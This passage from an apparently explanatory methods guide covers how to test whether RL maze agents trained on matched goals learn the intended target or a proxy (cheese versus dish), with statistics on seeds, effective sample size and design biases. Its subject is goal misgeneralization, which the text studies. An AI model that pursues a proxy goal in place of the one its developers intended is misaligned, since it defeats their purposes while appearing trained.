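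The cheese moved within a small region during this network's training, which favored learning both influences. Training at α = 0 might not favor learning both. Still, the finding is a reason to report how each agent's choices vary with distance and layout, not only whether it is a "cheese agent" or a "corner agent".

### What a match should produce

If complexity alone determines which goal an agent learns, agents trained at α = 0 on matched goals should go to each of two equally distant targets about half the time, averaged across seeds. A clear departure from half would mean that something else matters, such as salience, or that the goals were not equally complex.

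As with the cheese and the dish, an average of 50% can come from agents with no preference or from a mix of agents with opposite preferences. Opposite preferences are plausible, given how much the seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour mazes.

The spread of results across agents separates these cases. Let q be an agent's true probability of choosing the proxy, and suppose the experimenter observes m independent choices from each agent. The variance of the observed shares is

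$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share})=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{m}.$$

With 100 choices per agent, if every agent were equally likely to choose either goal each time, the agents' shares of proxy choices would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If half the agents always chose the proxy and half never did, the standard deviation would be about 50 points. A plot with one dot per agent would show the difference.

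An agent with a share of 50% could also be following the layout, for example by always taking the left branch. To identify such agents, the experimenter runs each maze several times, with the agent sampling its actions at random as it did in training, and also runs the maze with the objects' positions swapped.

| Agent | Share choosing the dish | Same object when the maze is repeated | Same object when the squares are exchanged |
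|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the layout | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always prefers the dish | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always prefers the cheese | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Real agents will fall between these extremes. An agent that chooses the same object in 90% of repeats but in only 15% of exchanged mazes is mostly following the layout, even if its overall share is 50%.

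These outcomes also differ in how much an experimenter can learn from training one agent. If every agent is undecided, the experimenter learns roughly what the others would do, but if agents are decided in opposite directions, the experimenter learns almost nothing about the others.

### Counting agents instead of episodes

Each independently trained agent counts as one observation, because the test is about what training tends to produce. Running more episodes measures an agent's preference more precisely, but it doesn't show what training with another seed would have produced.

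Suppose 14 of 20 agents usually choose the proxy. If each agent were equally likely to favour either goal, the two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p=2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}\approx0.12.$$

This is weak evidence of a preference, however many episodes each agent plays. The 95% interval for the share of agents favouring the proxy runs from about 46% to 88%. If 15 out of 20 agents had favoured the proxy, the p-value would be 0.04.

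Now suppose each of the 20 agents plays 100 episodes, and 1,400 of the 2,000 episodes end at the proxy. Treating the episodes as independent would give a p-value far below one in a billion. The error is large because an agent that chose the proxy once will probably choose it again. If ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same agent, n agents with m episodes each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

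independent choices. With ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 episodes are worth about 40. Doubling the number of episodes adds less than one. With ρ = 1, they are worth only 20, one for each agent.

Reinforcement-learning researchers met a similar problem when comparing algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with only the seed changed between runs. A t-test comparing five of the runs with the other five found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). Five seeds per group were too few for a reliable comparison, even though each run contained a great deal of data.

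*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates an experimenter will accept. If 70% of all agents trained this way would favour the proxy, an experiment with 20 agents has about a 42% chance of reaching p < 0.05. An 80% chance requires about 50 agents.

Showing that agents have no overall preference between the two goals can take more agents than showing that they have one. If some agents consistently pursue the intended goal and others consistently pursue the proxy, it takes about 100 agents to estimate the share pursuing each goal to within 10 percentage points. Fewer are enough if each agent sometimes pursues one goal and sometimes the other, because results then vary less between agents.

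Classifying each agent by its majority choice also discards information. If 20 agents choose the proxy 56% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, a t-test on their shares gives a p-value of about 0.003. This is clear evidence of a small average preference, even though no agent has a strong one. The t-test is less suitable when agents have strong preferences in opposite directions. If 14 agents always choose the proxy and six never do, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.07, while the exact test gives 0.12. Colas and colleagues warn that tests can misstate their error rates when the data violate their assumptions.

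*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With one shared generator, adding five dish channels to a network would use up extra random numbers when the program sets the starting weights. The two versions of the environment being compared would then differ in their mazes as well as their number of channels. Separate generators let the experimenter pair runs that start with the same maze sequence and analyse the difference within each pair.

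### Errors that push the result in a known direction

More seeds reduce chance variation but don't correct a biased design. Four errors are especially likely, and the experimenter can usually work out which way each one moves the result.

- **An unmatched third proxy.** If agents learn an easier goal that leads to the proxy target, as "move right" leads to the wall, the experiment overstates the preference for the proxy. If the easier goal leads to the intended target, it understates it. "Go to the nearest object" can do either, depending on the distances.
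- **A capability failure counted as a preference.** Suppose agents reach the dish in 45% of levels, the cheese in 35% and neither in 20%. Counting every missed cheese as misgeneralization gives 65%. Among levels where the agent reached an object, the figure is 56%. Counting trips to the dish as a share of *all* levels gives 45%, which wrongly suggests a slight preference for the cheese. Accidental contact adds another error, which a test with an invisible object can estimate.
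- **A match on the wrong measure.** If the goals match only in the information about position, and the cheese is harder to detect, the experiment overstates the preference for the proxy. Matching training times can fail in the same direction if the cheese was closer in its calibration run, because that advantage disappears in the main training, where both targets share a square.
- **Roles never swapped.** Suppose agents trained at α = 0 on a coin and a flag go to the flag in 70% of test levels. If the experimenter has called the flag the proxy, this looks like a 70% preference for the proxy. Calling the coin the proxy turns the same data into a 30% preference for it. The agents favour flags, and the labels had no effect on their training. When α is above zero, relabelling is not enough, and the experimenter has to train new agents with the roles swapped.
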